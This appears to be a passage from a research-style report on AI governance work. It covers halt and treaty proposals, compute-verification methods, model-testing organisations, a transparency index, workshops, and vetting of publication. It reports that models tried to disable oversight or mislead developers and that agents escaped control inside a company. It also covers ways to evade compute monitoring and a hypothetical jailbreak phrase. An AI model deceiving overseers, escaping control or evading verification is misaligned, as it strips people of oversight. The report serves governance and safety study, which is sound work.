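| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
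|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop, then stop together | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | The American government races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Companies continue with little government involvement | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Rival powers slow each other by threatening to wreck AI projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

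"Lock-in" means that bad values or rulers become permanent, for instance under a global dictatorship.

The researchers based these ratings on their own judgement, and rated the halt as if countries had already achieved it. That makes it look better than campaigning for a halt would be. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 40% and a halt would reduce it to 5%. If campaigning has a 5% chance of bringing about the halt, it reduces the risk by 1.75 percentage points on average. A modest law that cuts the risk only to 35%, but has a 50% chance of passing, reduces it by 2.5 points. If campaigning had a 10% chance of success, it would be the better choice. The comparison therefore depends heavily on politics. Barnett and Scher seem to accept this, since they list political feasibility first among the assumptions that would change their plans if wrong.

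Many of their questions would also matter to people who oppose a halt. For example, they rate research on how much compute frontier models will need as useful in all four scenarios. They also mark which projects would suit officials or AI developers better than outside researchers, so a government institute could use the agenda without agreeing with its conclusion.

### How inspectors might check a halt

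The team had already studied how the United States and China could each confirm that the other was keeping an agreement on AI development (Scher and Thiergart, 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*). The paper assumes that a skilled and well-funded state might try to cheat.

The first job is to find the chips. Timed signals like those discussed in the Chip Security Act debate might help locate them once chips are harder to tamper with. Physical inspection could start immediately, with inspectors visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none are removed.

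It is harder to confirm that known chips aren't carrying out a large training run. One method is compute accounting, in which a data centre's operator keeps a register of what its chips do and inspectors check it. The operator then has to show that the unexplained chip time is too short for a violation.

For example, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If each chip manages about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, a reasonable rough figure for Nvidia's H100, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 556,000 chip-hours. If inspectors can account for 95% of the month's chip-hours, the remaining 360,000 are too few for the run. But after two such months, 720,000 are unexplained, and a developer could have finished the run by spreading it over both months. To rule this out, the inspectors would need to account for a larger share of the chip-hours or show that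 the unexplained hours in the two months couldn't have gone to the same project.

Scher and Thiergart describe several ways to check the register:

- Inspectors could repeat a sample of the recorded work in a neutral data centre, if the two countries could agree on one.
- They could limit the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together have to exchange large amounts of data, while chips that answer users mainly send out text. A group of 128 chips with fast internal connections and a very slow link to the outside could still serve users but would be poor at joining a larger training run.
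- They could attach a secure processor to each chip to compare what is in its memory with what the owner declared. The processor would sit in a case that destroys it if someone tampers with it. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version in under two years.

Countries might also want to test each other's models. They could run the test in a secure area of a chip that accepts only code both sides have approved, so the tester would never see the weights. This could confirm that the tested model was the one in use, but it wouldn't fix weaknesses in the tests.

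Scher and Thiergart think verification is probably feasible even if governments need it soon. They say most of the methods would take years to develop, but human inspectors can replace much of the missing technology. Relying on inspectors makes the politics harder, since an American president might accept a sealed device in a data centre more readily than a Chinese inspector with a camera.

The team has since moved on to more detailed engineering. The 2026 posts that MIRI lists from the team's blog include studies of secret training spread over many sites, ways information can leak out of a data centre, and whether limits on connections would prevent training.

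### The proposed treaty

MIRI posted a draft treaty online when Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and its governance team expanded the draft into a longer proposal that November. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, suggests that the United States and China lead a coalition that other countries would join for the benefits or under pressure. The two powers would be the first members of the coalition's governing council, and each could use its own intelligence agencies to check for cheating.

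The agreement would limit the size of training runs and forbid anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The last column below shows why the limit is so low, using the same rough speed as before.

| Training compute | Rule | Time needed with 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Up to about two weeks |
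| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | About two weeks to four years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | More than four years |

Someone with 16 hidden chips could therefore break the monitoring rule fairly easily but would struggle to break the ban. A group that hid and linked many such clusters would be more dangerous, so the team studies training across many sites.

The ban would start at a tenth of the training compute at which the EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the ban would have made training it illegal. People could keep using existing models, and the agreement would make exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

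Its most controversial part is a ban on some research. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computing power, and Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a training run at the 10²² threshold could match today's 10²⁴ run in a little over four years, since 3^4.2 is about 100. Governments would then have to monitor smaller and smaller computers, eventually including personal ones.

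The problem may be much worse. In December 2025, a blog post from the team presented evidence that the compute needed to match an existing ability might fall by a factor of 60 a year. At that rate, the same change would take about 14 months. Success would then depend mostly on the ban on research, which is much harder to verify than a count of chips.

To enforce the restrictions on research, countries would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services. Inspectors would also check that smaller training runs used only approved methods. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. They acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea and compare these restrictions with the controls on nuclear and chemical weapons. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because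 an AI researcher may need only a notebook to have a useful idea, without any of the telltale substances or equipment that chemical weapons inspectors can look for.

Critics could also object that a system for tracking chips and scientists would suit an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. This is a strong answer if superintelligence is close and its makers can control it. Someone who expects slower progress would have more reason to worry about surveillance.

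Another objection is that AI could soon do alignment research itself, so a short pause would be enough. The team answers that a system weak enough to be safe may be too weak to solve the problem, and that a stronger one might not be trustworthy. The team isn't certain that automation would fail, but considers relying on it an irresponsible gamble.

By its own account, the proposal would probably have been sufficient if countries had adopted it in 2025, but could become inadequate with delay. Countries have not adopted it, and companies have meanwhile given more of their research to AI. The proposal includes a gradual version that begins with transparency and confidence-building measures, the only part that governments seem at all likely to adopt soon.

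### From model tests to policy

METR and Apollo Research took up policy after they already had test results. METR began as the evaluations project of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, and became independent in late 2023. In one of its early tests, before OpenAI released GPT-4, it examined whether the model could gather resources and copy itself. The model couldn't, but companies need to know what they will do if the next one can, and METR helped developers write policies for that case.

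METR's work testing AI models led it to criticize how they were tested, in its January 2025 article *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. Companies and outside evaluators had concentrated on testing in the weeks before a public release, which METR argued was too late for some of the most serious risks. Thieves could steal a model as soon as it existed, employees could misuse it, and a model with unintended goals could cause harm while working inside the company. METR recommended testing during development, better forecasts of models' capabilities, stronger security and more openness about unreleased models.

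A company might finish training a model in January, use it for its own research from February and ask an evaluator to test it in May. If the model turns out to be dangerous, the company can cancel a launch planned for June, but it has already run the risks of using the model internally for three months.

Apollo Research, founded in London in 2023, specialises in testing whether models deceive the people who use or develop them. In December 2024 it reported that several leading models sometimes tried to disable oversight or mislead their developers when this helped with a goal the testers had given them. Its governance team then considered where such behaviour would do the most damage.

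The result was *AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025), by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, which Barnett and Scher also cite. It is about "internal deployment", a company's use of its own models before or without releasing them. Stix and colleagues described two main dangers. In one, a company uses a deceptive model for AI research, and the model influences later systems. In the other, a company gains enormous power from AI that nobody outside the company knows about. They looked at how other dangerous industries control products before sale and at whether existing laws could cover internal use. They recommended that companies extend their safety policies to internal models, decide who may use these models and for what, share important information with governments, and plan with governments for emergencies.

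Events in 2026 supported both papers. In their review of the year, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) write that agents began to escape control inside OpenAI in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. They add that METR's investigation, published on 26 August, helped show that the events were much worse than the first announcements implied. AISI's directors gave the Prime Minister a similar warning in November.

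Testing models gives METR and Apollo evidence MIRI's governance team lacks, and developers have a reason to listen to people who know their models. But METR and Apollo need developers' cooperation to get the best evidence. MIRI needs no access to a model to design a treaty, so it can propose measures that every developer would oppose.

### Money, staff and audience

MIRI's governance team is small. Four researchers, including a former lead designer of the video game *Teamfight Tactics*, wrote the proposed treaty. MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, including $3.2 million on public outreach and $2.3 million on research. The research budget funds most of the governance work and is about a fifth of what GovAI spent in 2025.

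In early 2026 the team offered eight-week fellowships that paid $1,200 a week, or $9,600 in all (Brewer and Barnett, 2025, *Announcing*). That is enough to let someone try the field, but it doesn't compete with a one-year post at RAND.

MIRI has more money than it did a year ago. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), about 350 donors gave $1.8 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million. An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million, which roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. Moskovitz supplied about 61% of this money, so MIRI, like GovAI, depends on a few donors. There is little sign that his investment in Anthropic limits MIRI's conclusions, since MIRI wants to stop Anthropic from developing frontier models.

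MIRI also tries to avoid donors who want a detailed justification for each project. In a discussion of its 2025 fundraiser, a MIRI employee said that it wanted the freedom to try unusual things, each with a small chance of working. Such funding gives its researchers more choice than a government contract would, although they still work for an organisation with one overriding aim. METR has sought independence differently, accepting free access to models and computing credits from developers but no payment for its evaluations.

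Nonprofits that took different routes into governance also address different audiences. METR and Apollo write largely for AI companies and the officials who oversee them. MIRI's team has sent comments to American agencies, taken part in the working groups for the EU's Code of Practice and spoken to the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers about verification. MIRI has also briefed members of Congress, and its chief executive testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons.

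MIRI's governance team says on its website that it doesn't focus on advocacy or on informing the public, which MIRI leaves to other staff. Outsiders may not notice this division of work. In 2026 MIRI published an article in *The Hill* calling for a global halt and started AI StopWatch, a daily source of news and commentary. An official who reads one of the team's papers on chip monitoring will probably know what MIRI wants governments to do with the chips.

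The team was still active in autumn 2026. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) reports that the team had six papers accepted for a workshop at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. Its later work includes a review of reward hacking, in which models exploit flaws in how people score them, and a study of how governments could lose the ability to stop AI development.

### Does the conclusion come before the research?

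MIRI's research leaders have put the chance of human extinction at more than 90% if governments don't respond aggressively. Anyone who believes this will find it hard to recommend anything short of a halt. The agenda calls all three alternatives "reckless and dangerous", and its 400 questions are mainly about how to make a halt work.

Readers challenged this pessimism about alignment when MIRI announced its strategy. One argued that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had attacked the problem in an original way, and that many of them shared the same assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence that nobody would succeed. The reader added that physicists had spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein showed they didn't need it. Another worried that MIRI would lose credibility if alignment research appeared to make progress. A MIRI employee replied that alignment was only part of the organisation's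 message, but admitted that without this pessimism they would be much less keen on government intervention.

Barnett and Scher, of MIRI's governance team, say that their agenda represents the team's views and not those of MIRI as a whole. They list the beliefs that would change their plans if wrong, including those about the difficulty of alignment, the speed of progress and the weakness of defensive technology. They also argue that people who disagree about alignment should still want an off switch, because it would help against terrorism and other threats.

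In the treaty proposal, Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. This reply is less convincing. A 10% risk would certainly justify great sacrifices, but the best action depends on what else could reduce the risk and on what people would lose from a decades-long halt. Someone who thought better testing could cut the risk from 10% to 2% might reasonably prefer to try that first.

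MIRI's prior view determines its main recommendation and most of the questions it studies, but has much less influence on its answers to technical questions. For example, other engineers can check whether a slow connection prevents a group of chips from joining a training run, and the answer doesn't depend on how likely anyone thinks extinction is. The team has also published results that are inconvenient for its own plan, such as the possibility that algorithms improve 20 times faster than its treaty assumes.

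METR and Apollo have prior views too, since people who weren't worried about AI escaping human control would probably not have built tests for it. But a test can give a reassuring result. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October 2026, it had serious doubts about the company's evidence, but its best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models had indeed been low that July. MIRI's research on how to enforce a halt can't similarly show that a halt is unnecessary.

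People who don't share MIRI's pessimism may still use its technical work. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask for a halt, but they said the world lacked the means to slow down deliberately. Methods for monitoring chips would be among the first things such an effort would need.

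## What do university groups and conference workshops contribute?

University groups train researchers and publish methods in enough detail for others to check. They don't need a developer's permission to produce their best-known regular output, an index of how much AI companies disclose. At conference workshops, academics and nonprofits can try out their ideas on engineers, and government institutes can look for recruits. But university researchers rarely see a model before its release, and by the time a journal publishes their work, the models they studied may be out of date.

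### Oxford, Stanford and their partners

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative relies heavily on doctoral students. Applicants propose a technical project to the university's computer science or engineering department, and the initiative can pay for their studies. Its *Technical AI Governance Programme* lists eight doctoral affiliates and a larger group of staff and faculty. The initiative's two directors are Robert Trager, who studies international relations, and Maike Osborne, a professor of machine learning. New recruits need not have worked on AI governance before. One new postdoctoral researcher, Rivka Mitchell, had specialised in the mathematics of random networks, according to the initiative's *AIGI Autumn Newsletter*.

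Most of the programme's known funding comes from one donor, which is also one of GovAI's largest funders. Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* records a four-year grant of £4,251,555, which Open Philanthropy recommended in March 2025 to create the programme. That is about £1.06 million a year for students, postdoctoral researchers and visiting academics.

Oxford pays less than the government. *Vacancies*, a page from the Oxford research group TSG Lab, lists a two-year postdoctoral job at the initiative in 2026 for £49,119 to £58,265. Most of the technical jobs that AISI advertised in 2025 had salaries starting at £65,000.

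Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) works more like a hub. Foundation models are general-purpose models that people adapt to many tasks. CRFM runs the Foundation Model Transparency Index with the MIT Media Lab, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy and another Stanford institute. The latest edition has eight authors, of whom five worked at Stanford and one each at MIT, Princeton and Berkeley. This lets a researcher at MIT join a large project without MIT having to set up a governance institute.

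The Princeton centre already had experience investigating companies from outside. Its director, Arvind Narayanan, led a project that uncovered how companies collect and use personal information. Stanford's RegLab, directed by law professor Daniel Ho, builds demonstration projects that use machine learning in public policy. Both men sit on the index's advisory board, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

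Academic careers mainly reward original papers in selective journals and conferences. This suits a doctoral student, who can spend years on one method, whereas a GovAI seasonal fellow has three months. It suits routine measurement less well. Officials need repeated counts to see whether anything has changed, but a researcher who counts the same thing every year gets less credit each time.

### Scoring companies on what they disclose

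The transparency index is an exception, since the team has produced three editions. It has 100 yes-or-no indicators, and a company gets a point for each one on which it discloses enough. In the latest edition, 34 indicators cover the resources that went into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and release, and 36 cover how people use it and what the company does about the effects. One indicator is the amount of computing power used in the final training run, and another is whether the company has published a policy to protect whistleblowers.

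The index measures openness, not safety, so a company can earn a point by clearly describing a poor practice. It can also earn one by admitting that it lacks information, such as how much energy its training used, and naming the supplier that has it.

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, describe how they produced the scores:

1. They contacted 23 companies and asked each for a report on its flagship model. Seven agreed.
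2. They wrote reports themselves for six important companies that hadn't, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, using only public documents. An AI agent searched the same kinds of sources. On average it found additional information on 13 indicators per company and missed information that people had found on eight. It also returned irrelevant material, so people had to check everything.
3. Two team members independently scored each company on each indicator, which made 1,300 pairs of scores. They agreed on 89.4% and settled the other 138 by discussion.
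4. They sent every company its scores and invited corrections. The average score rose by about ten points as a result.

The agreement rate is good and much better than chance, but less impressive than it looks. Before the companies replied, the average score was about 31, and two scorers who each awarded points at random 31% of the time would still agree in 0.31² + 0.69², or 57%, of cases.

The companies' replies are useful criticism, since the companies know their own practices best. But inviting replies also favours companies that put more effort into the process. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that companies that wrote their own reports and engaged more with the team scored considerably higher.

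| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Who gathered the information | The team | The companies | Companies for seven, the team for six |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Agreement between scorers | 85.2% | 85.3% | 89.4% |

Wan and colleagues conclude that the progress of 2024 has reversed, but the averages alone are weak evidence for this. They made the indicators stricter, and only nine of the 100 stayed the same, so a company that disclosed as much as before could have lost points. They also scored different companies, several of which had not taken part.

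Other evidence supports the conclusion better. The share of companies that filed a report when the team contacted them fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Some companies also stopped publishing information they had previously published. AI21 Labs, for instance, reported using 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train its 2024 model but gave no figure for the next one, even though it was among the three most open companies.

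IBM got the highest score, 95, including all 34 points for the resources behind its model. xAI and Midjourney each got 14 overall. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic each got at most three of the 34 resource points. IBM operates in the same industry, so competition and lawsuits over training data can't fully explain why the others disclose so little. But IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may ask for more documentation than chatbot users do.

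No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the questions used to test its model. Such overlap can inflate test scores. Suppose 20 of the 100 questions in a test were in a model's training data, and the model answers all 20 correctly from memory but gets only half of the other 80 right. It scores 60, although it would score about 50 on new questions. A regulator that sees only the published score can't tell that it is inflated.

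### How a workshop differs from the main conference

Conferences matter more in machine learning than in most subjects, and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) is one of the most influential. Papers at its main conference go through months of review and appear in formal proceedings, and hiring committees treat them much like journal articles.

A workshop is a smaller meeting, usually lasting a day, that a group of researchers proposes and runs alongside the conference. Its review is quicker than the conference's, and most workshops are "non-archival", which means that authors can later publish the same paper elsewhere. The *Call for Papers* (2025) for a December workshop on private AI governance set deadlines of 17 October for submissions and 31 October for decisions. Regulatable ML's *Call for Papers* (2025), for a workshop on machine learning and regulation, allowed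 just over three weeks between the two.

Workshop reviewers can spot an obvious mistake in two weeks but can rarely repeat an experiment, so acceptance at a workshop is weaker evidence of a paper's quality than acceptance at the main conference. However, workshops give researchers criticism while they can still change the work.

Workshop organisers also have to apply again each year. According to ICML, two workshop chairs selected all of its 2026 workshops without outside reviewers. A new field that depends on one workshop could lose its main meeting if the chairs preferred other subjects.

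### The governance workshops at ICML

The first Technical AI Governance workshop took place at ICML in Vancouver on 19 July 2025. Four of its eight organisers, including Trager and Osborne, belonged to the Oxford initiative. Anka Reuel of Stanford and Lisa Soder of the think tank interface were also organisers. According to ICML, both technical and policy specialists reviewed each submission. This is unusual at a machine-learning conference, where reviewers who can judge whether a method works may not know whether a regulator could use it.

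ICML's *Workshop on Technical AI Governance* (2025) lists 27 papers, five of them as talks, by 163 people. Seventeen of the papers had four authors or fewer. The longest author list had 34 names, led by Shayne Longpre of MIT and including several members of the transparency index team, Markus Anderljung of GovAI, and Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. Three researchers from MIRI's governance team also had a paper, and Aidan O'Gara, an Oxford doctoral affiliate, led a team of ten that presented one of the talks.

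The subjects were close to regulators' practical problems. *Technical Infrastructure for AI Oversight*, from interface, mentions monitoring what models can do, making outside audits reliable, detecting problematic training data and stopping dangerous AI activities.

The workshop also helped with recruitment. The organisers' social event that evening drew 225 people, and staff from several national institutes used it to talk to potential recruits, according to TAIG @ ICML's *Technical AI Governance @ICML 2025* (2025). Meeting people who have already chosen to work on governance helps institutes that can't match company salaries.

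A second workshop followed in Seoul on 10 July 2026. Soder and Wei's *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research* still described the field as lacking "a consistent, dedicated venue". MIRI, a nonprofit rather than a university group, won the best paper award with one of its governance team's six papers, according to its *Summary* (2026).

The winning paper, by Naci Cankaya, is about checking inference, which means running a trained model to get answers. An inspector who wants to know whether a data centre is answering users' questions, as its owner says, can rerun some of the questions on separate machines and compare the answers. Comparing them is difficult because chips round numbers at each step, so the order of a calculation can change the result. A chip that kept only three significant figures would get 1,000 for 1,000 + 4 + 4 if it added from left to right, but 1,010 if it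 added the fours first. Real chips keep more figures but have the same problem.

An inspector who accepts approximate matches because answers seem to vary randomly lets a cheat hide information in the small differences. Cankaya found that most of this apparent randomness comes from how a developer sets up its hardware and software. If the inspector knows those details, the answers can match exactly, even on different hardware.

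Another of the papers was less encouraging for MIRI's plans. Robi Rahman simulated training spread across many small sites and found that a developer could exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, the highest threshold in current regulation, with less than $4 billion of hardware. Each site would be too small to trigger monitoring. The cost would deter most companies but not a determined government. An academic workshop is a good place for such a result because engineers who train models are better able than officials to find a mistake in the simulation.

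In May 2026 two nonprofits, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, held a related workshop beside IEEE S&P, a computer security conference. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how to prove claims about AI systems without exposing secrets such as model weights. Security specialists are useful critics of such proofs because they are used to assuming that someone will cheat.

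Officials have also spoken at some of these events. The workshop on private AI governance took place in December 2025 at EurIPS, a machine-learning conference in Copenhagen. Carlos Mougan, who had helped to organise the first ICML workshop, and Wout Schellaert spoke there for the EU AI Office about how much evaluation a systemic risk justifies (EurIPS, 2025). Oliver Makins of AISI spoke about testing whether agents take unauthorised actions.

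These officials run or design tests, so they can use a good method directly. People who write laws are more likely to attend an event designed for them. *Technical Innovations for AI Policy* (2025) lists a talk by Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, and an introduction to technical AI governance by Ben Bucknall, another organiser of the first ICML workshop. Participants could use what they heard but not reveal who said it. This probably made the discussion franker, but it left outsiders less to check than a published paper does.

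### A conference paper that asked for technical staff

The 2024 paper *Position* is an example of what academics can publish at a main conference. It is a position paper, which argues for a view instead of reporting an experiment. Reuel and Trond Arne Undheim of Stanford wrote it with Soder and Bucknall, who was then at GovAI. They read policy documents from the EU, the United States and China, identified the techniques that each one relied on, and asked whether those techniques existed.

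Policymakers have often adopted AI rules without the technical means to implement them. The EU AI Act calls for attention to bias in the datasets behind high-risk systems, but researchers have no agreed technical definition of fairness. The American executive order of 2023, since revoked, required companies to report on the training of powerful models, but no government could verify whether someone was training one. Chinese rules required recommendation systems to promote "mainstream values", but no training method could guarantee that a model would always follow the values its developer chose.

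Reuel and colleagues argued that governments needed more technical staff to notice such problems and more research to solve them. Otherwise, they warned, badly designed rules could burden researchers and help large companies shut out smaller ones without making AI safer. They also argued that technology alone could not settle questions about values.

Researchers have since made progress on some of the technical gaps. At the 2026 workshop, Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari presented software that can tell from signs such as memory use and power consumption whether a chip is training a model, without reading the data on the chip. They also described how to build versions that could catch training disguised as something else. This is an early answer to the verification problem in the 2024 paper.

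AISI's staff has grown quickly, but the AI Office's safety unit and the American centre are still small. It is hard to credit the paper with any of this hiring, since AISI was already recruiting before the paper came out. Reuel, Soder and Bucknall, who co-wrote it, later had a more direct effect. They helped to start the ICML workshop where national institutes looked for staff, and Bucknall worked as a technical adviser to AISI, according to MATS's *Benjamin Bucknall*.

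Researchers also leave for industry. Kevin Klyman, who worked on the 2025 transparency index, took a job in October 2025 at Google, one of the companies the index scores. Wan and colleagues disclosed the move, said the scores were final before it happened, and had a colleague review his contributions. That is a reasonable way to handle the conflict, but such conflicts are likely to recur when companies pay so much more than universities.

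### Early access, slow journals and the arXiv limit

University groups usually can't study a model until it is released. The transparency index covered each company's flagship model as of May 2025 and published its results in December, when several of those models already had successors. This delay does little harm to an annual study of companies' practices, but it would make a study of a new model's cyber skills almost useless to an official who had to prepare for the launch.

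Academics can avoid the problem by choosing questions that don't require early access, such as those about public documents, open-weight models or the behaviour of chips. But university researchers may then be unable to check what a company or AISI says about an unreleased model. Oxford researchers told MPs that even the UK could not rely on continued access to the most advanced AI, according to the Oxford Martin School. Their own access is less secure than that of AISI, which has agreements with several developers.

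Links to officials depend a good deal on individuals. For example, Marta Ziosi, a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford, was a vice-chair for the EU's Code of Practice, and others at the initiative have met politicians at events in Parliament. Such contacts can give a researcher influence, but they may disappear when a two-year contract ends.

Formal publication is slow. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, 2025) was released in May 2024 but did not appear in a journal until 2025. Researchers normally avoid the wait by posting papers on arXiv, a free server that checks submissions but does not peer-review them. An official can then read a result within days and decide how far to trust it.

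AI has made this route busier. Monthly submissions to arXiv roughly doubled in two years and reached 40,363 in September 2026. On 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. It called the limit a stopgap in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026) and said moderators were seeing more thin papers on narrow subjects.

The limit should rarely stop a governance team from publishing, because co-authors can presumably split the submissions among themselves. Submitting MIRI's six workshop papers in one month would have required three people, and the papers had four lead authors. A researcher who works alone and writes many short technical notes is more affected, and may have to combine them or post some elsewhere.

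The limit has not reduced total submissions so far. Times Higher Education (November 2026) reported that they rose again in October, to 42,152, or about 1,360 a day. Nobody in a ministry can read more than a tiny fraction of these papers. Posting a paper quickly is therefore less of an advantage than it used to be, and a workshop whose reviewers understand both engineering and policy could save officials a lot of searching.

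## Who decides what may be published?

A researcher's employer usually has the final say on publication, but a client, a government or a developer that supplied access may also have a veto. Researchers at universities and nonprofits can often take a rejected paper elsewhere, while government researchers usually can't. In June 2026, American officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. Within six weeks it had resumed publishing assessments of Chinese models, but there is little sign that it has done so for American ones.

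### Four reasons to withhold a result

Governments keep some research secret to protect national security. Suppose a government tests whether a model can find a software flaw that its own spies already use. A detailed report would reveal the flaw, so the government classifies the report, and an employee who leaked it could go to prison.

Commercial confidentiality protects a company's business. A tester with early access may learn how a model works, when it will launch or which customers already have it. Some of this stops being sensitive once the model launches, but a training method can stay valuable for years.

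The term "information hazard" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Information Hazards* (2011) defines it as a risk from spreading, or potentially spreading, true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The genetic sequence of a deadly virus is a data hazard, because the details are dangerous. An idea hazard can be dangerous without details, since knowing that a kind of weapon is possible may prompt someone to build it. An attention hazard arises when someone points out the importance of information that is already available.

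Bostrom's definition of an information hazard is very broad. It covers a report that names the model with the weakest safeguards, because criminals could use the report to choose a model. But customers could also use it to avoid that model, and the developer would have a reason to improve the safeguards. Anyone who wants to withhold such a report should therefore have to show that publishing it would probably do more harm than good, not just that it is hazardous.

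Officials may also withhold a result for political or reputational reasons, such as to avoid embarrassing a minister, a company or the institute that produced it. They rarely say so, which makes this motive harder to detect. Outsiders have to infer it, mostly by asking whether secrecy, confidentiality or a hazard could explain the decision.

### One finding, six approval processes

Suppose researchers discover an unusual phrase that, in 80% of attempts, makes a model write working attack code it would normally refuse to write. The phrase is an information hazard until the developer blocks it. After that, the 80% figure is mainly embarrassing to the developer. The model's name may be confidential if the model hasn't launched.

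| Process | Who can veto publication | Main grounds | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Its leaders, its parent department and, in practice, senior political officials | Security, confidentiality, hazards; sometimes convenience | Internal for researchers; freedom-of-information law for outsiders |
| Developer's review | The developer, if the testing agreement allows it | Confidentiality; sometimes approval of the whole text | Negotiation, or whatever the contract provides |
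| RAND's review | RAND's managers; also the client for some government work | Quality; classified or sensitive information | Authors can answer reviewers or ask for reconsideration |
| AI Act, Article 78 | The authority that holds the information | Trade secrets, investigations, security | EU courts; the European Ombudsman for refused documents |
| Nonprofit's own policy | Its leaders or an advisory board | Ethics, hazards, the organisation's mission | Usually none |
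| Workshop's peer review | Reviewers and organisers | Quality and relevance | Usually none, but authors can publish elsewhere |

AISI would normally tell the developer about the phrase before release. It could then publish the 80% figure and leave out the phrase, much as it published the size of its biology results without the details of its high-risk tasks. A researcher who wanted to say more could complain to a manager but couldn't force the department to publish. Members of the public have more formal rights under Britain's Freedom of Information Act. Someone whose request fails can ask the department to reconsider, then complain to the Information Commissioner, and finally go to a tribunal. The Act has exemptions for national security and commercial interests, so this process would be unlikely to reveal the phrase.

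The terms of a developer's review are set by a contract that outsiders usually can't read. The mildest terms let the company check a draft for confidential information. In its August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR disclosed a stricter condition that required OpenAI's communications and legal staff to approve the report. Lawyers can point to a trade secret, but a communications team protects the company's reputation, so its involvement makes it hard to tell whether an objection is about confidentiality or the company's convenience. A tester could refuse to publish under such terms or break the contract, but might then lose access to the next model. By disclosing the condition, METR at least let readers take it into account.

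At RAND, reviewers from outside the project might ask how often the team had tried the phrase and whether it worked on other models. If the research was for a military client, the Defense Department might also check it for classified or sensitive information and demand cuts. Donor-funded work at CAST normally has no such client, so RAND itself would decide whether to print the phrase.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps to apply the Act, including members of the scientific panel and hired evaluators, to protect companies' source code and trade secrets. But the article leaves authorities free to issue warnings. If an investigation found a phrase that exploited a serious weakness in a model, the AI Office could disclose the weakness without explaining how to exploit it. The company could ask the EU courts to stop the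 release of its secrets. A journalist refused access to the file could ask the Commission to reconsider, then go to the Ombudsman or the courts. A panel member would have no similar right to publish the file alone.

If a nonprofit found the phrase in a commercial product and had no agreement with the developer beyond the terms of service, its own leaders would decide whether to publish. Some nonprofits have a more formal process. For example, an advisory board had to authorise publication of Active Site's biology trial. Many computer security researchers report a flaw privately and wait, often for 90 days, before publishing.

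Workshop reviewers could reject the paper because the team had tested too few prompts, but the team could still post it online the same day. Authors often post papers before reviewers see them. Peer review can therefore improve a paper or withhold approval, but it is a poor way to contain an information hazard.

### How CAISI came to stop publishing

Some information about CAISI's work disappeared from public view before any order about classified testing. Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had removed its announcement of that month's testing agreements from its website. The link first led to an error message and later to CAISI's home page. The Commerce Department and the White House did not immediately explain the removal. Secrecy is a weak explanation, since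 the press had already covered the agreements.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave three departments 60 days to create a classified way of measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". One was the Treasury, and the other two were to work through the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The NSA's director would decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models".

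The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". It stated that nothing in this part authorised a compulsory licence. The Commerce Department had only a consulting role, through NIST's director. The order did not mention CAISI, although CAISI already tested unreleased models.

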